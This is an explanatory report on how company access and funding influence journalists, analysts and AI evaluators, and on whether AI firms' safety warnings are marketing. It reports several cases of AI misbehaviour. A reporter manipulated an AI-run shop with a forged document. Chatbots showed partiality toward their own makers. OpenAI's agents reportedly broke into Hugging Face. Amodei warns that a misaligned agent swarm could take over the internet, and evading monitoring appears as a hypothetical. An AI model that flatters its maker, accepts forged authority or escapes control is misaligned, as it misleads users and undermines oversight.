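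At about the same time, Anthropic offered the shop to The Wall Street Journal, where Joanna Stern and nearly 70 colleagues ran it for three weeks. The first version gave away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic then sent the version with a better model and the AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which held firm for a while. A reporter showed Claudius a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour Cash's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed it on to Seymour Cash, who accepted it, and everything was free again.

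Cooper had seen the same arrangement and heard that it helped. The journalists found the shop's weakness because they could choose their own attacks and keep trying for days. Anthropic deserves credit for proposing this, since it already knew that the shop was easy to fool, though it also chose a test in which failure would be funny and cheap. Graham told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones customers use, so the collapse is only weak evidence about those models. Even so, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had led to AI-run shops and cafes within a year.

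### When the demonstration is staged

No public evidence suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic faked what visitors saw, but Theranos, an American blood-testing company, faked demonstrations. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed that a small machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. According to a 2018 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff pricked potential investors' fingers in demonstrations and let them believe that the Theranos machine would analyse the blood, but in several cases ran the tests on other manufacturers' equipment.

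In July 2015 Joe Biden, then vice president, toured a Theranos site in California and praised it as the laboratory of the future. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company later that year, wrote that Theranos had filled a room with its own devices for the visit because its working laboratory relied heavily on commercial machines. The equipment Biden saw was real, but it led him to the false conclusion Theranos wanted, which is deception even if nobody on the tour told a direct lie. In January 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, of defrauding investors.

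Former employees gave Carreyrou the story, and federal inspectors later found serious failings in the company's laboratory. Inspectors tour a building much as visitors do, but they can also ask for any record, and the host can't refuse without consequences.

### Do visits change what people write?

No published study appears to measure how visits affect coverage of AI companies. The closest evidence comes from war reporting and medicine.

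During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military placed several hundred journalists in its units, where they lived and travelled with the troops. Michael Pfau and colleagues (2004) analysed articles that large American newspapers published in the opening days of the war. They found that these "embedded" reporters wrote more favourably about the military in general, and about individual soldiers, than other reporters did. The embedded reporters' articles also focused more on single events and less on the wider war.

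This comparison can't show that living with the troops caused all of the difference. A reporter riding in a tank column will write more about soldiers than one attending briefings in Washington because they cover different subjects. Embedded reporters also depended on the troops for their safety, unlike visitors to a data centre. Outside researchers who work on a company's premises for weeks probably resemble embedded reporters more closely than journalists who visit for an afternoon do. The tendency to write about single events may also apply to short visits, though, since they supply vivid scenes but seldom statistics.

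James Orlowski and Leon Wateska (1992) studied doctors whom drug companies had invited on free trips to conferences at holiday resorts. They tracked a hospital's use of two drugs for 22 months before each conference and 17 months afterwards. Average use rose from 81 units to 272 for the first drug and from 34 to 87 for the second. Use at other large American hospitals did not follow the same pattern. The researchers interviewed ten of the invited doctors for each drug, and most believed the trip would not affect what they prescribed.

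The study is small, and the doctors may have learned something useful at the conferences. The companies may also have invited doctors who were already interested in the drugs. But use of both drugs more than doubled, even though most of the doctors had expected no change, so an editor shouldn't put much weight on a reporter's assurance that a free trip made no difference.

Xu's method for studying mergers would also work for press visits, because only some of the outlets that covered the Abilene announcement had sent a reporter to Texas.

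### Who pays, and what readers learn

Journalists' codes treat press visits mostly as a question of money. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells its members to "refuse gifts, favors, fees, free travel and special treatment" that could compromise them, and to disclose any conflict of interest they can't avoid. The Associated Press sends reporters on organised trips it considers newsworthy and pays their way, with possible exceptions when the cost is hard to work out, as with military flights. New York Times staff may accept free transport only when they have little or no choice.

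These rules are easiest for large newsrooms to follow. A freelancer or small trade publication may not be able to afford a flight to Texas, and a company that wants friendly coverage can offer a free seat to someone with no such rule. In that case, disclosing who paid is the sensible minimum. Neither Goldman nor the Associated Press report on Abilene states who paid for the reporters' travel, though the agency's policy implies that it covered its own costs.

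Even when reporters pay for their own travel, however, the hosts still decide what they see. In Abilene, guides chose which halls to show. Readers would learn more from a sentence or two on who picked the interviewees, whether a press officer sat in, and what the reporter asked to see and could not. Goldman came close to this by mentioning the police escort and the guided halls, and by calling the event a showcase. Smith told readers that the seminar was off the record, so they could work out why an article about a visit to OpenAI spent so much space on the furniture.

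## Does access to a company make analysts kinder to it?

Unlike a reporter, who may visit a company once, a stock analyst follows the same company for years and questions its managers every quarter, so each side has many chances to reward or punish the other. Industry analysts, who advise technology buyers, also depend on briefings from the suppliers they compare. In AI, independent research groups such as Epoch AI do similar work by estimating what models can do, and they sometimes need developers' money or cooperation.

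A stock rating can include a judgement about safety. According to *Die Mega-Bullen sind los* (2026), a German report on the first ratings of Anthropic's shares, Patrick Walravens of the brokerage Citizens cited the way the company builds safety into its models as one reason for his positive rating. He also listed earlier cases of models behaving in unintended ways among the risks. He presumably relied on what Anthropic and others had published for both points.

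### Ratings for companies that need money

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and what analysts write affects how cheaply they can raise the money. OpenAI filed draft paperwork for a share sale in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but the public can't read it yet. OpenAI recently had to accept a smaller funding round and a lower target valuation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

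Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. CNA's *Anthropic draws bullish Wall Street calls ahead of Nasdaq debut* listed five brokerages' first ratings, all positive, with price targets from $105 to $155 against an offer price of $83. When the shares slipped below $83 the next week, two more brokerages issued buy ratings. In *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*, Chittum (2026) found one dissenter, the fund manager Ken Mahoney, who thought too much about the company remained unknown. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued the shares at about $76, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* By early December the shares were trading 45% above the offer price, so the optimists have looked right so far.

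The banks that sold Anthropic's shares earned about $550 million in fees, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares set for Nasdaq debut today*, so they have an obvious reason to favour the company. But American rules stop those banks from publishing research on the shares for at least ten days after the sale, so the brokerages that published on the first day were probably not among them. Those brokerages' enthusiasm could come from a wish to stay on good terms with Anthropic, ordinary optimism about a fast-growing company or good judgement. The ratings alone can't show which, but finance researchers have found ways to investigate the reasons behind them.

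### What happens to analysts who downgrade

Outsiders can't hear what managers tell an analyst in private, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, inferred how much managers share from the accuracy of the analyst's forecasts. An analyst who gets more information from a company should predict its earnings more accurately. Suppose two analysts each miss a company's earnings by five cents a share, and then one upgrades the shares and the other downgrades them. If the first misses by three cents the next time and the second still misses by five, managers may have given the first more information. The same pattern across thousands of pairs would be much stronger evidence than a single case.

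Using roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, the researchers found that analysts who upgraded a company gained significantly more accuracy, relative to other analysts, than those who downgraded it. Matsumoto said in University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006) that managers can freeze out a critic by barring the analyst from meetings, canceling appointments, not returning calls or refusing to take the analyst's questions on conference calls. Matsumoto added that analysts who expect this treatment may not publish a negative report at all. The study could not count reports that nobody wrote, so it may understate the problem.

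Companies hold a call each quarter to present their results, and managers choose which analysts may ask questions, a form of access that anyone can observe. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, studied transcripts from 2002 to 2005 and found that the more favourably analysts rated a company, the more likely they were to get a question in. A turn is valuable even though everyone on the call hears the answer, because an analyst who has built a detailed estimate of, say, a company's data-centre costs can ask for the one missing figure and learn more from it than the other listeners do.

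Downgrades reduced participation only for less prestigious analysts. Managers can probably ignore an obscure analyst without much consequence, but investors would notice if a famous one fell silent. If AI companies behave similarly, a small research group would have more to fear from criticizing them than a large bank would.

Access can also affect an analyst's career. *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management?* (2016) studied analysts who had to find new jobs after their brokerages closed. Those whom companies had regularly invited to ask early questions did better than colleagues from the same brokerage. Some of this advantage reflected skill, but employers also appeared to value the connections themselves.

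### Changing minds or choosing friends

These findings show that kind analysts get more access, but not that access makes analysts kinder. A company can benefit from choosing friendly analysts without changing anyone's opinion. *Playing Favorites* describes a call that Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap, held in April 2007. Eleven analysts covered the company, but it let only a few take part, all with favourable recommendations. They joked with the chief executive, one complimented the company's cash strategy, and hardly anyone asked a difficult question. The other analysts could still write what they liked, so an investor who read all the analysts' notes would have had a more balanced picture than one who only heard the call.

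Westphal and Clement's *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts* (2008) argues that executives with bad news to disclose do favours for analysts, who give better ratings in return. The University of Texas at Austin's *Business professors show that one good turn elicits better stock ratings* (2007) gives the main figures from their 2000–2003 surveys. Of the analysts who responded, 63% reported receiving favours from top executives. Those who had received at least two were half as likely to downgrade a company after poor results as those who had received none. When a company bought a business outside its main field, which investors usually dislike, analysts who had received favours were 65% less likely to downgrade it.

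Most of the favours were modest. The most common, at 28%, was an introduction to a manager at another company, followed by career advice at 20% and an offer to meet the analyst's clients at 13%. Help getting into a private club or similar organisation made up 6%. Jonathan Stokes of the CFA Centre, part of the professional body for investment analysts, told International Business Times that talking to a company's suppliers is part of an analyst's work. That is a fair objection to counting every introduction as a favour, but it doesn't apply to help with club memberships.

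Executives did more favours the further their company had fallen short of its earnings forecast, which is when an honest analyst has most reason to downgrade. This makes it less likely that the favours came only from friendship, and the researchers also controlled for how much executives and analysts socialised. But executives may have chosen analysts who were unlikely to downgrade them anyway. The size of the effect also warrants some caution, because James Westphal led the research on favours to journalists as well, and one of those papers reported a headline effect several times larger than its published coefficients implied.

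Companies probably do reward friendly analysts with access, and access probably does make analysts friendlier, but the evidence for the first is stronger. If companies only choose whom to talk to, people can correct for much of the bias by reading more analysts, but if access or the fear of losing it softens opinions, all the analysts may lean the same way.

### What Regulation FD changed

Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that took effect in October 2000, bans publicly traded companies from giving material non-public information to selected analysts or investors without also giving it to everyone. Information is material if a reasonable investor would want it when deciding whether to trade. Before the rule, a finance chief could warn a favoured analyst at a large bank about a weak quarter without telling small investors.

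After the rule took effect, Chen and Matsumoto no longer found that favourable analysts gained extra accuracy. But their data ended in June 2002 and covered only about 20 months under the rule, compared with seven years before it, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. Mayew's transcripts, all from after the rule, still show managers favouring friendly analysts, because choosing who asks a question on a public call is legal.

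Private contact also kept some of its value. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2012) studied conferences at which brokerages introduce company managers to investors. When a brokerage had hosted a company, its analysts' recommendation changes moved the share price more than those of other analysts, especially in the days after the conference. Their earnings forecasts were also more accurate and timely. Nathan Sharp, who surveyed more than 700 analysts with three colleagues, said in IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014) that managers still seemed to give valuable information to certain analysts, though he had expected the rule to make private conversations of limited use.

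Ratings may still have become fairer. In *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*, Chen and Palmon report that recommendations responded more evenly to good and bad news after the rule and a 2003 legal settlement that separated banks' research from their investment banking. The two reforms came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

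The rule does not yet cover OpenAI, which has not sold shares to the public, and it did not cover Anthropic until recently. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, some investors cut their estimate of its value from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company had shared financial details at an investor event, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Now that it is listed, Anthropic would normally have to publish such information at the same time as it shares it with investors.

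Even for a listed company, the rule covers little of what outsiders need to know about AI safety. Investors would surely care if a government was about to ban exports of a model, so a company couldn't tell only its favourite analyst. They might not care that the model had tried to evade monitoring in 3% of test runs, so the rule might not cover that result, although a risk assessor would care about it. The rule stops a company from telling some investors before others, so a company that tells no one about a bad test generally complies. It also doesn't cover what a company tells journalists, or evaluators who have promised to keep the information confidential, and it doesn't cover favours such as career advice, because they aren't information about the company.

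### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's dealings with OpenAI involved a contract rather than favours. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test of mathematics problems of which the best models solved about 2%. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI did not publish them, so developers could not train models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, a new version of Epoch AI's paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

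In January 2025 a post on the online forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing problems by email to keep the answers from leaking. The post argued that most people believed only Epoch AI would have the questions and run the test.

Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as a funder, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly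 before OpenAI unveiled o3.

The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was paying for the work. It told some of them, but not systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the forum discussion and wrote that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition. He also wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI said it took the money because tests on this scale are expensive, and that it had approached several other possible funders first.

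A verbal agreement did not reassure commenters on the forum. One contributing mathematician doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, even if it were in writing. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. If it can run the problems whenever it likes, it can compare dozens of experimental models and keep whichever techniques raise the score. Competitors could not do this. One commenter still thought it was worth speeding up AI progress to inform the world about it.

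In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that withholding the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI was a weak safeguard, because if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI could pay mathematicians to do the same. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had acknowledged that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score but thought it was genuine, because OpenAI had no incentive to lie. Romer replied that a false claim can benefit a technology company even if the truth comes out later, as long as it helps the company get far enough ahead. He predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer test o3 independently.

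His argument about the 50 problems is sound, though nobody has shown that OpenAI did this. His prediction was wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's results for September 2025, in which o3 came fifth, below 25%. OpenAI's later model GPT-5 came first with 24.83%. Epoch AI had therefore published a lower score for o3 than OpenAI, its funder, had announced. The gap does not prove that OpenAI invented its figure, because the o3 it released differed from the one it had tested in December, and models usually score higher with more computing time.

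Later results also make the original claim look less suspicious. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose account comes from a contributor to the test's hardest set of problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90% by summer 2026. Anthropic had no special access to the problems, as far as anyone has disclosed.

There is little sign that OpenAI's money made Epoch AI's scores kinder. In return for the money, though, Epoch AI kept quiet about the funding until the day OpenAI announced a record score. Readers that day could not know that the company reporting the score owned the questions, and some mathematicians had contributed without knowing about the funding, so they had no chance to refuse because of it. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly.

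### Asking a chatbot about its maker

A company can also influence analysts with whom it has no relationship, if they use its AI model to summarise news or assess a scandal. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from *The New York Times* and links on the technology forum Hacker News, and registered their method in advance. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 different prompts. In some prompts they asked only for a summary, and in others they asked how badly the story reflected on the company or whether a subscriber should boycott it.

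Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for tone, content and whether it left out anything important. Some models are gentle about everyone, and some companies have milder scandals. The researchers therefore measured how much more favourable a company's models were about its own stories, after allowing for how those models treated stories about rivals and how other companies' models treated the same stories.

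Suppose Claude's answers average 3.0 on stories about Anthropic and 2.8 on stories about rivals, while other companies' models give both sets the same score. The gap is 0.2 points, and the widest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points, so the partiality score is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05, close to what the researchers found for Anthropic.

| Company | Partiality towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
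|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. xAI's score is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's is about 0.14, which no analyst would notice in a single conversation. Individual answers could be more striking. In one example, which the researchers chose because it was unusually favourable to Anthropic, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post by a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. Claude advised the user not to change "anything significant" about the relationship.

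Finke and Casper checked two other explanations. The scoring models came from the same seven companies, but showed no detectable bias towards their own makers. Models might also have doubted stories about events after their training ended. Anthropic's models did seem to question stories about Anthropic more often than stories about others (22% of answers against 9%), but adjusting for each model's training date barely changed the results. It remains possible that models behave differently when they suspect a test. The newest model from each of the four companies was the least biased, or nearly so, which could mean that companies are fixing the problem or that newer models are better at recognising an experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that the study did not cover.

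The danger for an analyst is greatest when the model gives an opinion, such as whether an incident reflects badly on management. The researchers advise journalists and other researchers to use models from more than one company, or none. Using several companies' models may not be enough, because the study did not test whether models also favour companies their makers have invested in, as Google has in Anthropic.

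Finke and Casper say their study can't explain why the models behave this way. They suggest that a company might have trained its model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training it on employees' writing, or that the model might have developed the tendency by itself. As possible evidence of intent, they cite the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave, where it asks Claude to be cautious about causing Anthropic reputational harm. This evidence is weak because the passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and Anthropic also asks Claude in the same document not to favour the company's interests when helping users. Based on what is known, the models' answers distort the picture an analyst gets, but nobody has shown that the companies meant to deceive anyone.

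Finke and Casper recommend that developers train models to disclose the conflict of interest. Two of the Claude models already did so occasionally. In one answer, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to tell a user whether to boycott Anthropic, citing "an obvious conflict of interest".

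## Are AI companies' warnings about their own products marketing?

Communications offices usually want a product to look safe, but AI companies also warn that their own models could help attackers, escape control or even threaten humanity. Critics call these warnings marketing. If they are right, outsiders who repeat a company's warnings are advertising its products. But a warning can attract customers and still be accurate, so the company's motive doesn't show whether the warning is true.

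### What a company gains from frightening people

A claim that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, described "existential risk" as Anthropic's marketing department. Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, argued that by predicting mass job losses, Sam Altman tells investors that they can't afford to miss the boom.

Warnings can also lead to rules that suit large companies. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for an outside audit, the fee would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 25% for a startup that takes in $20 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) made this argument about Dario Amodei's proposals, which included audits but not product liability, whose cost would grow with the harm a company's products cause. It named Meta as the competitor with most to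 lose, though by its own figures Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits. A federal approval process might hurt Meta more if models that anyone can download had trouble passing, since Meta releases such models. A rule that applied only to the largest models would spare most startups.

Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the debate had returned to existential risk while military AI systems were already killing people. The Los Angeles Times ran the story as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, called the warnings a "misdirection play" and objected that Altman and Amodei talk like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent.

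### What warnings cost

Many people in the industry held these views before they had anything to sell. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei began working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. Some who have left the companies are just as worried. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, still fears that AI could supercharge the creation of bioweapons. But he also criticizes the companies' campaign, and told the Associated Press that their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up.

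Warnings can also reduce sales. The export restrictions of June 2026 temporarily took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The companies' warnings may not have caused either decision, but a company that tells officials its model is dangerous makes such limits easier to justify.

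Amodei made a version of this argument in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. He listed choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin listed choices that pointed the other way, including $500 billion in computing deals and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agreed that Amodei's choices had been expensive, but also reported Amodei's concession that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Such lists are therefore unlikely to settle the question of motive.

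Companies also argue that silence would be worse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people need to understand how AI is developing inside the leading laboratories to have a say in it. This is a strong argument, because outsiders rarely see unreleased models and might otherwise learn of a danger only after someone had exploited it. It justifies issuing warnings but not exaggerating them, which sincere people also do.

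### The launch of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of severe security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent the model and $125 per million it produced.

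The abilities in the warning were also selling points. On the same day, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which hosts the model, advertised "a fundamentally new model class" that could find sophisticated flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

Anthropic's researchers published their evidence separately, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They described a few flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker remotely crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

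But more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of some of the withheld reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Changing even a comma in the document changes the string, and nobody can work out the text from the string. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, but other people can check that once the report is public.

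Critics wanted more evidence for Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the cybersecurity section of the model's 244-page system card did not list the flaws, break them down by severity or give a false-alarm rate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews.

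In those reviews, contractors gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level of it 98% of the time. The sample of 198 was large enough for a rough estimate, but it probably wasn't typical of the rest, because Anthropic sent its reviewers the flaws that looked most severe. The researchers wrote that they would have over a thousand more critical flaws "if these results hold", but the headline claim left out that condition.

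Anthropic later published a fuller count. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 90.6%, or nearly 1,600, were real. If the rest were similar, about 5,600 of the 6,202 would be real. The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer, who went through the count, rightly objected that the largest number was the model's own unchecked output. Still, the April claim of "thousands" was probably about right, though outsiders had little way of knowing that at the time.

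### Altman's bomb shelter

Two weeks after the launch, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast. He compared its message to warning people that a bomb was about to fall on them and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group.

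The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic was giving away the $100 million of use, although free use of an expensive product is also a common way to win customers. Altman had his own interest as the head of Anthropic's main rival. Less than five months later, OpenAI put similar limits on its Astra model. That makes it hard to argue that companies restrict such models only to sell them, though Altman could still be right about Anthropic's motives.

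### What the British tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview and had tested earlier models in the same way since 2023. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, AISI's task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results of two kinds of test.

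In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

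The institute also reported that the model failed a second simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment. Neither simulated network had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

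Journalists reported these results differently. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* emphasised the completed attack, while Tom Quinn wrote that Anthropic's claims were still unsettled. The developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the tests supported Anthropic. He was right about the model's skill, but the institute tested it on exercises and simulations, so its results neither confirm nor refute the count of flaws in real software.

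They do count against one popular suspicion. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks, and proposed discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until there was better evidence. That is a reasonable rule, and a reader who followed it would still have changed their mind here. Suppose someone initially sees a 30% chance that a model is a large advance in hacking, and thinks a company would announce one every time it was true and half the time it wasn't. The announcement raises the probability to

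0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

If an outsider then runs a test that a large advance would pass nine times in ten and an ordinary model one time in ten, a pass would raise the probability of a large advance to about 89% for a reader who gave the announcement some weight. A reader who ignored the announcement would go from 30% to about 79%. The test brings their estimates to within about 10 points of each other, even though they disagree about the company's honesty.

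Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. In February the institute had estimated that such abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend. Anthropic's warning was early, and within weeks it also applied to a competitor's model.

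The institute could check the claim only because Anthropic gave it the model. Testers who later used the public version, Claude Fable 5, had more trouble. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several organisations reported that the model's safeguards blocked some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Safeguards that prevent attackers from using a model's most dangerous abilities can also make it impossible for outsiders to measure those abilities.

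### The September calls to slow down

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a public post that accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' abilities. His reasons were that AI was starting to help build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

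Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating safety standards and limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, and eventually negotiating with authoritarian governments. Within a day, Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators too. Four days earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had told customers in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) that the company's new model was the world's "most intelligent and aligned".

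The Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they were courting investors before their share sales and preparing for the midterm elections, when the political climate could change. He expected them to use safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's centre for testing AI models, pointed out that the companies were promising to choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight from that centre. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator, and so has an interest in the outcome.

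An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and its record is a partial answer to Stosz. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had recently paused training its most advanced models. Because a pause costs money, it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

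The timing is weak evidence of marketing, though it looks suspicious. OpenAI had also suggested a slowdown in June, on the day it filed draft paperwork for its share sale, and TechRadar wrote in *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* that the coincidence made the statement read more like publicity. But in 2026 these companies were raising money, filing documents or releasing models almost every month, so nearly any warning would have come shortly before one of these events.

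Each company's commitments are more informative. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only thing Anthropic promised to do on its own was let others inspect it, while slowing down depended on other people's agreement. Amodei has a fair defence, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, a step that needed no rival's agreement.

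Stronger support for the charge came from a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, and which leaked that autumn. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. Calvin argued that it would also have made blocking a company's model extremely hard for the government. thezvi judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. A bill is better evidence than an essay of what rules a company wants, and this one suggests that Anthropic wanted regulation, but on terms it could accept.

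### Which warnings could outsiders check?

The companies' claims differ greatly in how far outsiders could test them.

| Claim | Who could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview can carry out long cyberattacks by itself | The UK AI Security Institute, with Anthropic's permission | True for a small, weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview found thousands of severe flaws | Reviewers and the software's maintainers | 90.6% of the 1,752 that people checked were real |
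| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its own records | True |
| Within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet | Nobody yet | Unknown |

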